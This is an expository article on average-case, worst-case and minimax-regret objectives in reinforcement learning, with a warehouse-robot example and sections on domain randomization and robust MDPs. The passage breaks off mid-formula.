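# Average-case, worst-case and minimax-regret objectives for reinforcement learning in uncertain environments

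## Three ways to score one policy across many environments

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. The agent usually learns in one environment and works in another. For example, a robot may practise in a simulator before driving on real floors, or a program that recommends treatments may learn from one group of patients before meeting new ones. Usually no single way of acting is best in every environment, so the designer has to decide what "good across all of them" means. Researchers use three main definitions. The agent can maximize its average reward across environments, maximize its reward in the worst environment, or minimize its largest shortfall from the best reward achievable in each environment. A different way of acting can be best under each definition, even with only three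 environments and three ways of acting.

### Environments, policies and returns

The standard model of an environment is the Markov decision process (MDP). *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) defines an MDP by a set of states, a set of actions, a reward for each step, a probability distribution over starting states, and a transition kernel. The kernel, written $P$, gives the probability of each next state for every current state and action; researchers also call it the dynamics. "Markov" refers to the assumption that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on how the agent got there. For a robot carrying boxes across a warehouse, the state might be its position and speed, and an action might be a push on the wheels. The kernel then gives the probability of a clean turn and the probability of a skid for each push at each speed.

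A policy, $\pi$, is a rule for choosing actions. The simplest policies depend only on the current state, while the most general ones depend on everything that has happened so far and may randomize. Running a policy in an MDP produces a stream of rewards $r_0, r_1, r_2, \dots$, and the return is their discounted sum. Its expected value is

$$R(\pi,P)=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t}r_t\right].$$

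The discount factor $\gamma$, where $0 \le \gamma < 1$, makes distant rewards count for less. At $\gamma=0.9$, a reward ten steps away counts for about 35% of its full value. $\gamma$ can also be read as the probability that the process continues after each step, with the agent earning nothing once it stops. Grand-Clément traces this interpretation to the original MDP models of the 1950s.

If the designer knows the kernel exactly, the goal is to find the policy with the highest expected return. But Suilen, Badings and colleagues, in *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (a separate tutorial with the same main title), point out that exact knowledge is often unrealistic. In reinforcement learning the designer can only estimate the probabilities from data, and estimates have errors. The single kernel that the designer estimated or trained on is the nominal model, $\hat P$. Return depends on the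 entries of the kernel in a complicated way, so a policy that does well under $\hat P$ is not guaranteed to do well under other kernels, even close ones.

Researchers describe a family of environments by adding a context, $c$, the parameters that specify one member of the family. (Researchers in environment design usually call it a "level".) *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Kirk, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) requires that the context change only between episodes, where an episode is one run from start to finish. Its running example is Procgen, a suite of video games with automatically generated levels. The context in Procgen is a seed number that determines the level, and in the standard test the agent is trained on 200 seeds and then scored on the full range. The survey suggests that in medicine the context is the patient, since patients react differently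 to the same treatment.

A context can change the rewards and the starting state as well as the dynamics. If only the dynamics vary, choosing a context means choosing a transition kernel. Let $V(\pi,c)$ denote the expected return of policy $\pi$ in context $c$.

### The three objectives

The average-case objective takes a fixed probability distribution $p$ over contexts and looks for the policy with the highest expected return under it:

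$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{c\sim p}\left[V(\pi,c)\right].$$

Kirk and colleagues define success this way, with $p$ covering the contexts in which they test the agent. Domain randomization, which trains the agent on environments drawn at random from a fixed distribution, optimizes the same objective.

The worst-case objective, or maximin, drops the distribution and keeps only a set $\mathcal{C}$ of contexts:

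$$\max_{\pi}\ \min_{c\in\mathcal{C}}\ V(\pi,c).$$

When the contexts are kernels, the set of contexts is the uncertainty set $\mathcal{P}$. In a robust MDP, the designer knows only that the kernel lies in $\mathcal{P}$. Grand-Clément describes the problem as a game in which the designer commits to a policy and an adversary then selects the kernel in $\mathcal{P}$ that gives this policy its lowest return. How hard it is to compute the best policy depends heavily on whether $\mathcal{P}$ is rectangular, meaning that the adversary can select the worst probabilities separately for each state.

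The third objective needs one more definition. The regret of a policy in a context is the best expected return that any policy could achieve there, minus the return this policy gets:

$$\text{Regret}(\pi,c)=\max_{\pi'}V(\pi',c)-V(\pi,c).$$

Minimax regret selects the policy whose largest regret is smallest:

$$\min_{\pi}\ \max_{c\in\mathcal{C}}\ \text{Regret}(\pi,c).$$

*Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (Dennis, Jaques and colleagues, 2020) brought this definition into the training of deep reinforcement learning agents.

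Dennis and colleagues, like many others, use "minimax" on its own for training against the worst case, so "minimax" and "minimax regret" name different objectives. "Regret" can also mean the total reward that an agent forgoes while it is still learning. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives a bound on this second kind of regret for MDPs small enough to write out as a table. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the bound grows as $\sqrt{HSAT}$, where $H$ is the length of an episode, $S$ and $A$ are the numbers of states and actions, and $T$ is the total number of steps. The regret in the formulas above is that of a finished policy and does not depend on how long the policy took to learn.

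### Three policies on three floors

Suppose the warehouse robot will work on a floor that is dry, damp or icy, with probabilities 0.80, 0.15 and 0.05. It has no sensor for grip. The designer must install one of three policies before knowing the floor's condition, and the robot keeps that policy throughout. The first three columns of numbers give expected returns.

| Policy | Dry (0.80) | Damp (0.15) | Icy (0.05) | Average | Minimum | Largest regret |
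|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 10 | 0 | 0 | **8.0** | 0 | 5 |
| Careful | 7 | 5 | 0 | 6.35 | 0 | **3** |
| Timid | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | **1** | 9 |

Fast has the best average. It earns nothing on a damp or icy floor, but those floors are rare, and $0.80\times 10=8.0$ beats Careful's $0.80\times 7+0.15\times 5=6.35$.

Timid has the best minimum because it is the only policy that earns anything on ice. A designer who follows the worst-case objective therefore chooses a robot that moves slowly on every floor and earns 1 point on each, giving up 6 or 9 points on a dry floor to gain 1 on an icy one. Fast and Careful both have a minimum of zero, which doesn't reflect how well either does on other floors.

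For regret, start with the best return in each column: 10 on dry, 5 on damp and 1 on ice. Fast's regrets are 0, 5 and 1. Careful's are 3, 0 and 1, and Timid's are 9, 4 and 0. Careful has the smallest maximum, so minimax regret selects it. Earning zero on ice costs Careful only one point of regret, since no available policy earns more than 1 there. (A designer who may choose by lottery can do better still. Installing Fast with probability 3/8 and Careful with probability 5/8 brings the largest expected regret down to 1.875.)

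These results depend on the robot not knowing which type of floor it is on. With a grip sensor, one policy could drive like Fast on dry floors, like Careful on damp ones and like Timid on ice. It would earn 10, 5 and 1, with zero regret everywhere, and come first on all three scores. Definitions in the literature differ on whether the agent can observe its environment. Kirk and colleagues allow both contexts that the agent can observe and contexts that it cannot. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, assume in their main analysis that the agent observes the level. One policy can then be optimal in every level, but the choice of objective still matters because real training stops short of the optimum or leaves some levels out.

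### What the designer has to supply

The average-case objective requires a distribution. The probabilities need not be exact, because Fast beats Careful whenever a dry floor is more than 5/3 times as likely as a damp one. A designer with no data has a harder problem, because even with equal probabilities, the better policy can depend on how the floors are divided. In the table above, equal probabilities favour Careful, which averages 4 against 3.33 for Fast. Suppose "dry" is split into dry concrete and dry tile, with the same returns on both, and each of the four floors has a probability of one quarter. Fast then averages 5 and Careful 4.75, so the choice flips even though the warehouse hasn't changed. The split doesn't affect either policy's minimum return or largest regret, because duplicating a column cannot change a minimum or a maximum.

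The worst-case objective needs only a set of environments. Timid ranks first whatever their probabilities, as long as the set includes ice. Without ice, the minima are 0 for Fast, 5 for Careful and 1 for Timid, so Careful wins. The designer therefore only has to choose what to include. One simple set that Grand-Clément offers contains every kernel whose entries are all within some $\epsilon$ of the estimate $\hat P$, so the designer has to choose the size of $\epsilon$.

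Minimax regret requires knowing the set of environments and the best achievable return in each, which means solving every environment separately. An error in one of those returns can change which policy it selects. Suppose an overlooked, reckless policy would earn 15 on a dry floor but crash so badly on a damp one that no objective would select it. Fast's largest regret stays at 5, Careful's rises to 8, and minimax regret now favours Fast. In complex environments, exact regret can't be computed because the optimal policy is unknown, as *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) notes, so researchers use estimates.

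Averaging the regrets over the designer's distribution ranks finished policies exactly as the average return does, so it doesn't add a fourth objective. *Information-Theoretic Minimax Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning based on Duality* (2024) calls this average Bayesian regret. The best achievable returns in the table average 8.8 whichever policy the designer installs, so each policy's average regret is 8.8 minus its average return, which gives 0.8 for Fast, 2.45 for Careful and 7.8 for Timid. Regret leads to a different choice only when the designer compares policies by their maximum regret.

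### Chance and ignorance

Every return in the table is an average over runs. Careful's 5 on a damp floor might mean that the robot earns 5 on every run, or that it earns 10 on half its runs and skids and earns 0 on the rest. None of the three objectives distinguishes these cases. Even "worst case" here means the average return on the worst floor. A designer who cares about bad luck on a known floor needs a risk measure, a rule that can give bad outcomes more weight than the mean does.

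Researchers call the luck aleatoric uncertainty and the ignorance about the floor epistemic uncertainty. Work on MDPs calls them "internal" and "parametric" uncertainty, respectively, according to *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2023). More data can reduce epistemic uncertainty but not aleatoric uncertainty. In an example from *Reinforcement Learning, Bit by Bit* (2021), a designer builds an agent for an arcade game without knowing which game it will be. Learning that the game is Tetris removes this epistemic uncertainty, but the shape of each new piece is still random.

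Chance and ignorance can also occur together. The designer may know that the robot skids at random on a damp floor, but know only that the probability is between 0.1 and 0.3. *Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* (2023) treats a set of possible transition probabilities as ignorance about chance, and an uncertainty set of kernels has the same form.

In a simulator, the line between context and chance is partly a matter of choice. The simulator's random events come from a seed, so one could treat every seed as a context and leave nothing to chance. Kirk and colleagues choose not to, arguing that nobody controls such randomness in the real world. If seeds were contexts, the worst-case objective would have to account for the unluckiest run as well as the worst floor.

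The context probabilities, such as the 0.80 for a dry floor, might be frequencies from years of warehouse logs or one engineer's hunches. Decision theorists reserve the word "ignorance" for cases where even a hunch is missing. Peterson's *Decisions under ignorance* applies it to people who know their options and the possible outcomes but cannot assign probabilities to the states that lead to those outcomes. Dennis and colleagues match all three objectives to classical rules for such decisions: uniform domain randomization to Laplace's principle of insufficient reason, worst-case training to Wald's maximin, and their own method to Leonard Savage's minimax regret rule.

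An agent can also learn about its environment while it acts, if its policy can use what it has seen. In one of Grand-Clément's examples, the agent repeatedly chooses between two actions. One always leads to a good state with reward 1 and the other to a bad state with reward 0, but the agent does not know which is which. The best policy that ignores the past tosses a fair coin every time, and at $\gamma=0.9$ its worst-case return is about 2.37. A policy with memory tosses the coin once, sees which state it reaches, and chooses correctly from then on, which guarantees a return of about 4.29. An agent that knew the right action from the start would get about 4.74, and the difference of 0.45 is the expected loss from the first guess.

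## Expected return over a distribution of environments

Ordinary reinforcement learning optimizes the average-case objective if the simulator draws a context from $p$ at the start of each episode and keeps it until the episode ends. The draw is one more random event, like the robot's starting position, so the expected return of the whole process is $\mathbb{E}_{c\sim p}[V(\pi,c)]$. Chen, Hu and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-real Transfer*, call this process a latent MDP because the agent sees the state but not which MDP it is in.

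The objective also uses what the designer knows about how common each context is. In the warehouse example, a company that cares about total output over many shifts and can tolerate a bad shift has good reason to install Fast.

### Domain randomization, step by step

Domain randomization for deep networks became well known through work on images. In *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks*, Tobin, Fong and colleagues (2017) trained a network to locate objects on a table using only crude simulated images with random textures, lighting and camera positions. They hoped that, with enough variety in training, the real world would look like one more variation. On real webcam images, the network was accurate to about 1.5 cm on average.

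Peng, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2017), in *Sim-to-Real Transfer of Robotic Control with Dynamics Randomization*, varied the physics instead, for a robot arm that pushes a puck to a target. Their procedure is still the basic recipe:

1. Build a simulator that roughly matches the real machine.
2. Choose which parameters to vary and over what ranges. Peng and colleagues varied 95, including the mass of each link of the arm (from a quarter of its default to four times it), the puck's friction, the time between actions and the noise in the sensors.
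3. At the start of each episode, draw a value for every parameter. Most stay fixed for the episode, though sensor noise changes at every step.
4. Run the current policy and improve it with an ordinary reinforcement learning update. During training, a second network that estimates future reward receives the true parameters. The policy does not, because a real robot won't have them.
5. Put the finished policy on the real robot with no further training.

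On the real arm, a policy with memory trained with randomization succeeded in 89% of 28 trials, and one without memory succeeded in 67% of 12. A memoryless policy trained without randomization failed all 10 trials. The samples are small, so the benefit of randomizing is much clearer than the benefit of memory. Success also depended on which parameters were randomized. It fell from 89% to 29% when Peng and colleagues stopped varying the time between actions in training, and to 25% when they left out sensor noise.

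Choosing 95 ranges by hand is laborious. *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues, 2019) describes an algorithm developed at OpenAI that chooses them automatically. The algorithm starts from one calibrated environment. It repeatedly sets a randomly chosen parameter to one end of its current range, draws the others at random and measures how well the policy does. If the average score over several such tests is high enough, the algorithm widens the range at that end. If the score is too low, the algorithm narrows the range there. Unlike in plain domain randomization, the distribution changes during training, but the policy is still trained to maximize its average return over the current distribution.

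Both versions remain in use. *ADEPT* (2026) uses the automatic version to train robot hands, starting in zero gravity and increasing to full gravity as the success rate rises. *Remember Where You Walk* (2026) uses randomization for a legged robot that explores mazes, varying the body's mass and joint friction, gravity, the ground, motor strength and delays, and adding random pushes.

For example, in *ZEST*, Sleiman, Li and colleagues (2026) trained humanoid and four-legged robots entirely in simulation, with moderate randomization, and ran the policies on the real machines without further training. In one test, a Unitree G1 humanoid climbed onto and off a box that it couldn't see. Every trial that began within the training range of starting positions (10 cm and 0.3 radians either way) succeeded, while only some did outside it. The robot also climbed down from a 0.95 m box, although training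 covered only heights from 0.70 to 0.80 m.

### Why memory makes the best policy Bayes-optimal

A policy with memory chooses its action from the whole history $h_t$ of states and actions so far. If two contexts could have produced the same history, the agent can't tell them apart and must act the same way in both. The best it can do is to maximize the average of its future returns in all the contexts, weighting each by its probability given the history. If the contexts differ only in their dynamics, Bayes' rule gives those weights:

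$$p(c\mid h_t)\ \propto\ p(c)\prod_{k=0}^{t-1}P_c(s_{k+1}\mid s_k,a_k).$$

The agent's own action probabilities cancel because, given the history, they are the same in every context. A policy that acts this way at every step is Bayes-optimal for $p$ and has the highest expected return over $p$. Ignoring useful evidence would lower expected return, which training penalizes, so the designer doesn't have to program Bayes' rule into the agent.

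Suppose the warehouse robot can spin its wheels briefly before choosing Fast, Careful or Timid, and that they skid with probability 0.1 on a dry floor, 0.5 on a damp one and 0.9 on ice. After a skid, the probabilities of the three floors change from 0.80, 0.15 and 0.05 to 0.40, 0.375 and 0.225. The robot should then switch to Careful, which has an expected return of 4.675 against 4 for Fast. If the wheels grip, the probability of a dry floor rises to 0.90 and Fast has an expected return of 9. A skid happens 20% of the time, so the robot averages $0.8\times 9+0.2\times 4.675=8.135$, compared with 8.0 if it never tests. Testing therefore improves the average only if the test itself reduces the return by less than 0.135 points. After five skids in a row, Timid becomes the best choice. A policy trained to maximize average return can therefore choose Timid on ice without choosing it on every floor,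 provided that it detects the ice in time.

*VariBAD* (2019) states that a Bayes-optimal agent gathers information only insofar as doing so raises its expected return, and that it can never beat a policy that knew the context from the start. Formally, the problem is a Bayes-adaptive MDP. *A Tutorial on Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2023) explains that this kind of MDP tracks the agent's current uncertainty about the environment along with the environment's state. Solving one exactly is usually intractable because the number of possible histories keeps growing.

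Training a recurrent network, which carries a memory from one step to the next, can approximate the Bayes-optimal policy. *Learning to reinforcement learn* (2016) describes how such an agent adapts after its weights are frozen, since its memory still changes. According to *Meta-Learned Models of Cognition* (2023), the approximation holds if the network is expressive enough and training finds the global optimum. Nobody can guarantee that training a large network will find the global optimum, so the Bayes-optimal policy is only the target, and experiments are needed to measure how close the trained policy comes to it.

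In *LocoFormer*, Liu, Pathak and Agarwal (2025) provide strong evidence that one policy can perform nearly as well as policies trained for each specific environment. They trained a policy to maximize expected return over a distribution of randomly generated legged and wheeled robots, with a memory long enough to span several attempts at walking. They then tested it in simulation on ten existing robot models that it had never trained on, scoring it from 0 to 1 by how far it moved towards a goal. It averaged 0.96, compared with 0.99 for policies trained on the particular robot being tested. A policy with a short memory scored 0.78, even though it received a description of the robot's body. An older type of recurrent network with the same training scored only 0.37, so memory alone is not enough.

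On a real four-legged robot with one knee locked, the policy learned to walk on the other three legs within two or three seconds. In another demonstration, the robot had to balance on two legs without ankle motors. It fell on the first attempt and walked stably on the third, using its memory of the earlier failures. Liu and colleagues report no success rates for these demonstrations, so the evidence comes mostly from the simulated scores.

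Giving a policy memory doesn't always help. Sleiman and colleagues trained policies whose only history input was the previous action, and adding 0.4 seconds of history slowed or prevented learning within the same amount of training. They caution that a different network might change this. Their randomization was also moderate, so a policy probably had less to infer from its history than it would across robots with different bodies.

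### What a good average guarantees

Regret is never negative, and this is enough to turn an average into a guarantee for each context. Suppose a policy's average regret under $p$ is $e$. No single context can contribute more than the total, so

$$p(c)\,\text{Regret}(\pi,c)\ \le\ \sum_{c'}p(c')\,\text{Regret}(\pi,c')=e,\qquad\text{hence}\qquad \text{Regret}(\pi,c)\ \le\ \frac{e}{p(c)}.$$

With returns scaled from 0 to 1 and $e=0.01$, regret in a context of probability 0.2 is at most 0.05. In a context of probability 0.01 the bound is 1, which guarantees nothing because regret can't exceed 1. The agent could fail completely there, be perfect everywhere else and still have an average regret of 0.01. The bound can also be nearly exact in ordinary cases. Fast's average regret in the warehouse is 0.8, so its regret on a damp floor is at most $0.8/0.15\approx 5.3$, and the actual value is 5.

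The same step covers a change of distribution. If the agent trains on $p$ but works under $q$, then

$$\sum_c q(c)\,\text{Regret}(\pi,c)=\sum_c\frac{q(c)}{p(c)}\,p(c)\,\text{Regret}(\pi,c)\ \le\ e\,\max_c\frac{q(c)}{p(c)}.$$

If no context is more than twice as common in use as in training, average regret in use is at most twice that in training. If a context never appeared in training, the ratio of its frequency in use to its frequency in training is infinite, so there is no bound. Contexts that appear only rarely in training are also a weakness. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that an agent trained on average return can keep an unintended goal if the levels that would penalize that goal are rare enough.

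A designer can partly protect against high regret in individual contexts by drawing half of the training episodes from $p$ and half uniformly from all $N$ contexts. Every context then keeps at least half of its original probability and has a probability of at least $1/(2N)$. If average regret in this mixture is $e$, average regret under $p$ is at most $2e$, and regret in any one context is at most $2Ne$. The drawback is that $e$ may be higher, because half of the training episodes come from a distribution that the agent may never meet.

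All of this assumes that $e$ is small. When the context is hidden, even the best policy loses some return while it identifies the context. Chen and colleagues bound this loss for domain randomization over $M$ equally likely contexts. Suppose some policy has regret of at most $C$ in every context. Its average regret is then at most $C$, so the policy with the best average return also has average regret of at most $C$. Since each context has probability $1/M$, that policy has regret of at most $MC$ in each one. Chen and colleagues construct a policy with memory whose $C$ grows roughly as $\sqrt{H}$ in the episode length $H$, so the loss per step shrinks towards zero as episodes get longer. They also prove that no policy can improve on $\sqrt{H}$ in general.

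The result requires that the real environment be one of the $M$ and that the agent be able to get from any state to any other in a bounded expected time. Chen and colleagues show that without the second condition, the loss can grow in proportion to $H$. For example, a robot that tips over on ice in its first second and can't get up has learned what floor it is on but can't use that knowledge.

### Is the distribution arbitrary?

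A weakness of averaging over $p$ is that the designer often makes $p$ up. In domain randomization, $p$ is usually uniform over ranges the designer thought reasonable. Liu and colleagues list their hand-crafted family of robots as a limitation. In *Robust and Adaptive Planning under Model Uncertainty*, Sharma, Harrison and colleagues (2019) expect such distributions to be inaccurate and consider this a serious problem where safety is at stake.

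Moderate errors in the probabilities do limited harm, though. Let $\epsilon$ be the total variation distance between $p$ and $q$, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to the same set of contexts. If returns are between 0 and 1, moving from $p$ to $q$ changes any fixed policy's average return by at most $\epsilon$. The best policy under $p$ can lose $\epsilon$ while another policy gains $\epsilon$, so under $q$ it is at most $2\epsilon$ below the best policy. If the designer misplaces 5% of the probability, the loss is at most 0.1.

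This bound is for the exact Bayes-optimal policy, and approximations can be more sensitive to a wrong prior. Simchowitz, Tosh and colleagues (2021), in *Bayesian decision-making under misspecified priors with applications to meta-learning*, study Thompson sampling, in which the agent draws one context at random from its current beliefs and acts as if it were the true one. With average rewards between 0 and 1, they prove that a wrong prior lowers the agent's total reward by at most $2H^2\epsilon$ over $H$ steps. For $\epsilon=0.01$, their bound is 0.5 of a possible 5 points over 5 steps, but all 50 possible points over 50 steps. They also show that the $H^2$ growth is unavoidable for the worst priors. Over a very long run, the agent's experience should correct the prior, as long as the prior gave the true context some probability.

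Leaving a context out of the training distribution is a worse mistake than misjudging its probability. *Towards Reinforcement Learning for Space Robotics* (2026) reports tests of three policies for a walking robot on an incline. The policy trained without randomization fell in nine of ten trials. The second, trained with varied friction and some varied robot attributes, fell in some trials and succeeded in others. The third, trained on slopes of up to 20 degrees, could cross uneven ground. More accurate friction probabilities would not have added slopes to the second policy's training.

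Defenders of the average can reply that the choice of a worst-case set is also arbitrary. They are right that both designers must decide which contexts to include, and a designer who leaves out slopes gets no guarantee on slopes under either objective. Probabilities also limit the effect of including a doubtful context. Giving a new context a probability of 0.01 changes any policy's average by at most 0.01 on the 0-to-1 scale, whereas adding ice to the warehouse set was enough to make Timid the worst-case choice. But the average-case designer must also assign probabilities to the contexts. If there is no evidence for those probabilities, the choice between Fast and Careful can still depend on whether somebody counts dry concrete and dry tile as one floor or two.

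The two approaches also mix in practice. Sharma and colleagues let an adversary alter the designer's probabilities within limits, then optimize the average under the altered probabilities. *RobustRLlib* (Xi Chen, Fengqi Hu and colleagues, 2026), a library of 17 algorithms for robust, offline and safe reinforcement learning, classifies domain randomization as robust even though it optimizes an average.

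A designer with real data can rely less on guesswork. *Meta Reinforcement Learning with Finite Training Tasks* (2022) treats the true distribution as unknown and studies how well a policy computed from a sample of contexts will do on new ones. *Beyond Domain Randomization* (2026) runs simulation-trained policies on a real legged robot and uses the recordings to correct a learned model of the dynamics. Further training in the corrected model then lets the policy adapt to physical conditions outside the original randomization range.

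## Robust Markov decision processes and rectangular uncertainty sets

A designer who has no trustworthy probabilities for the contexts can instead solve a robust MDP, looking for the policy with the highest worst-case return over an uncertainty set $\mathcal{P}$ of transition kernels:

$$\max_{\pi}\ \min_{P\in\mathcal{P}}\ R(\pi,P).$$

Ho, Petrik and Wiesemann (2026) note in *Efficient Algorithms for Robust Markov Decision Processes with s-Rectangular Ambiguity Sets* that, for an arbitrary uncertainty set, even finding the worst-case return of one fixed policy is NP-hard, so an algorithm that handles every large instance quickly probably doesn't exist. Most research therefore restricts the shape of the set, usually by requiring it to be rectangular.

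### Two kinds of rectangular set

Written as a table, a kernel has one row of next-state probabilities for each state-action pair. In an sa-rectangular set, the adversary picks every row separately from that row's own set of candidates. In an s-rectangular set, the adversary picks all the rows of one state together, but separately from the rows of other states:

$$\mathcal{P}=\prod_{s,a}\mathcal{P}_{sa}\quad\text{(sa-rectangular)},\qquad \mathcal{P}=\prod_{s}\mathcal{P}_{s}\quad\text{(s-rectangular)}.$$

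Every sa-rectangular set is also s-rectangular. A set is s-rectangular if combining any two of its kernels, using the first kernel's rows for some states and the second kernel's rows for the rest, always produces another kernel in the set.

Suppose the warehouse robot drives through two aisles and the designer knows only that its probability of skidding is between 0.1 and 0.3. If both aisles have the same flooring, they share one unknown skid probability. A kernel with 0.1 in one aisle and 0.3 in the other is outside the uncertainty set, so the set is not s-rectangular and needs other methods. If each aisle has its own skid probability, the set is s-rectangular. If driving fast and driving slowly in the same aisle also have separate skid probabilities, the set is sa-rectangular.

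Grand-Clément traces the field to a 1973 paper by Satia and Lave, who used what researchers now call sa-rectangular sets and noticed a resemblance to the stochastic games Shapley introduced in 1953. In 2005, Iyengar and, separately, Nilim and El Ghaoui gave the sa-rectangular model its modern form, with algorithms for several ways of measuring distance from the nominal model. Le Tallec studied "state-rectangular" sets in 2007, and Wiesemann, Kuhn and Rustem introduced the name "s-rectangular" in 2013. Wiesemann, Kuhn and Rustem also proved that without rectangularity, the best policy may need to depend on past states and actions.

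### The adversary's own MDP

Rectangularity helps because, when the designer's policy is fixed, it turns the adversary's problem into an ordinary MDP with the same states. In state $s$, the adversary's action is to choose that state's rows from $\mathcal{P}_s$, and its reward is minus the designer's expected reward for the step. The chosen rows and the designer's action probabilities determine the distribution of the next state.

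A deterministic policy for the adversary specifies the rows for each state. Since $\mathcal{P}$ is a product set, every such combination of rows is a kernel in $\mathcal{P}$, so finding the worst kernel is the same as finding the adversary's best policy. Standard MDP methods can do this, and they find a single kernel that is worst from every starting state.

If the aisles share the same flooring, an adversary that chooses 0.3 in one aisle must also choose 0.3 in the other. An ordinary MDP cannot represent this constraint, because its decision-maker can choose any available action in each state regardless of its choices in other states.

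### The robust Bellman operator

Let $v(s)$ be an estimate of the worst-case return from state $s$. Value iteration, a standard way to solve an ordinary MDP, repeatedly replaces each estimate with the best immediate reward plus the discounted value of the next state. The robust Bellman operator $T$ adds the adversary's minimum to this update:

$$(Tv)(s)=\max_{\pi(\cdot\mid s)}\ \min_{P_s\in\mathcal{P}_s}\ \sum_a \pi(a\mid s)\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\left[r(s,a,s')+\gamma v(s')\right].$$

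For an sa-rectangular set, this simplifies to a worst-case score for each action and a choice of the highest score:

$$(Tv)(s)=\max_a\ \min_{p\in\mathcal{P}_{sa}}\ \sum_{s'}p(s')\left[r(s,a,s')+\gamma v(s')\right].$$

$T$ is a contraction, meaning that it brings any two estimates closer together. Suppose $v$ and $w$ differ by at most $d$ in every state. For a fixed action and row, the average next-state values under $v$ and $w$ also differ by at most $d$, because the weights sum to 1, and discounting shrinks the difference to $\gamma d$. The minimum and maximum can't widen the gap. If every number in a list changes by at most $\gamma d$, the smallest and largest numbers also change by at most $\gamma d$. Therefore

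$$\max_s|(Tv)(s)-(Tw)(s)|\ \le\ \gamma\,\max_s|v(s)-w(s)|.$$

It follows that exactly one estimate, $v^*$, satisfies $Tv^*=v^*$, and that repeated updates approach it from any starting point. Robust value iteration uses this fact:

1. Start with any estimate, such as zero in every state.
2. Apply $T$ to every state.
3. Repeat until no state's value changes by more than $\epsilon(1-\gamma)$. Every value is then within $\epsilon$ of $v^*$.
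4. In each state, use the action, or the action probabilities, that attain the maximum in $T$.

Grand-Clément shows that the resulting policy's worst-case return is at most $2\epsilon\gamma/(1-\gamma)$ below the best possible, or $18\epsilon$ at $\gamma=0.9$. Each sweep through the states multiplies the error by at most $\gamma$, so reducing the error to a tenth takes at most 22 sweeps at $\gamma=0.9$ and 230 at $\gamma=0.99$.

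The proof of contraction never used rectangularity. $T$ has a fixed point for other closed and bounded sets too, but $T$ always lets the adversary choose separately in each state. With the shared flooring, it would compute the worst-case return as if each aisle had its own skid probability, and the result could be too low. Grand-Clément proves that, among closed, bounded and convex sets, only s-rectangular ones make $v^*$ correct for every choice of rewards, starting distribution and discount factor. (A set is convex if it contains every mixture of its members.)

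### One backup by hand

An update of one state's value is called a backup. Suppose the robot is at a junction and can make a sharp turn. Under the nominal model, it enters a clear aisle worth 10 with probability 0.7, enters a crowded aisle worth 5 with probability 0.2, and stalls, which is worth 0, with probability 0.1. Leaving out discounting and any reward for the turn itself, the nominal value is

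$$0.7\times 10+0.2\times 5+0.1\times 0=8.0.$$

Let the uncertainty set contain every row within an L1 distance of 0.2 from the nominal row. L1 distance is the sum of the absolute differences between entries. Moving 0.1 of probability from one outcome to another uses up the whole 0.2, because one entry falls by 0.1 and another rises by 0.1. The adversary does the most damage by moving it from the best outcome to the worst, which gives the row (0.6, 0.2, 0.2) and a value of

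$$0.6\times 10+0.2\times 5+0.2\times 0=7.0.$$

In general, the loss is the radius times half the difference between the best and worst values, which here is $0.2\times 10/2=1$. Kumar, Levy and colleagues (2023) derive this formula and similar ones for other distances in *An Efficient Solution to s-Rectangular Robust Markov Decision Processes*, assuming the radius is small enough. If the radius were 1.6, the adversary could move 0.8 of probability, but the clear aisle has a probability of only 0.7. The last 0.1 would have to come from the crowded aisle, leaving a value of 0.5, whereas the formula would give 0.

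A wide turn has nominal probabilities (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) and a nominal value of 7.5. With the same radius, its worst-case value is 6.5, so the sharp turn, at 7.0, is still better. But if the company has tested the wide turn so often that its radius is practically zero, its worst-case value is about 7.5, and the wide turn is better.

If every row of an MDP has the same radius and Kumar and colleagues' formula holds everywhere, the adversary subtracts the same amount in every backup. All the values fall equally, so the best robust policy is the best nominal policy. For L1 sets, the formula holds everywhere only if every nominal probability is at least half the radius. This is rare in practice because most transitions are impossible. For example, a robot can't jump from one end of a warehouse to the other. If the set rules out impossible transitions, the adversary can move probability only among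 the states that an action can reach, and actions with more varied outcomes lose more value.

### When randomizing helps

In an sa-rectangular problem, each action has its own worst-case score, 7.0 for the sharp turn and 6.5 for the wide one. Randomizing between them gives an average of the two scores, which can't exceed the higher one. Some deterministic policy is therefore always optimal.

In an s-rectangular problem, the actions can share one budget. Suppose the adversary can change the transition probabilities of the two turns by a total L1 distance of 0.2. If the robot always turns sharply, the adversary uses the whole budget on the sharp turn and the value is 7.0. If it always turns wide, the value is 6.5. If it tosses a fair coin to choose, its nominal value is 7.75, and the adversary has to fix both rows without knowing how the coin will land. Damage to either turn counts only half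 the time, so the adversary can reduce the value by only 0.5, to 7.25, which is better than either deterministic choice.

Kumar and colleagues describe the optimal action probabilities for such shared budgets. For L1 sets, the policy chooses among the top few actions with equal probability. For L2 sets, which measure straight-line distance, an action's probability is proportional to how much its nominal value exceeds the state's robust value, and the policy never uses actions with nominal values below that.

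Grand-Clément gives a small example in which the best probability is irrational. There are two states, and $\gamma=1/2$. From the first state, action 1 reaches the second state with probability $p$ and action 2 reaches it with probability $1-p$. Otherwise the agent stays where it is. The second state pays 1 on every step forever, and action 2 earns an extra 1 when it succeeds. The adversary chooses $p$ between 0 and 1. If the policy chooses action 1 with probability $x$, its return is

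$$\frac{4(1-x)}{2-x}\ \text{ if } p=0,\qquad \frac{2x}{1+x}\ \text{ if } p=1,$$

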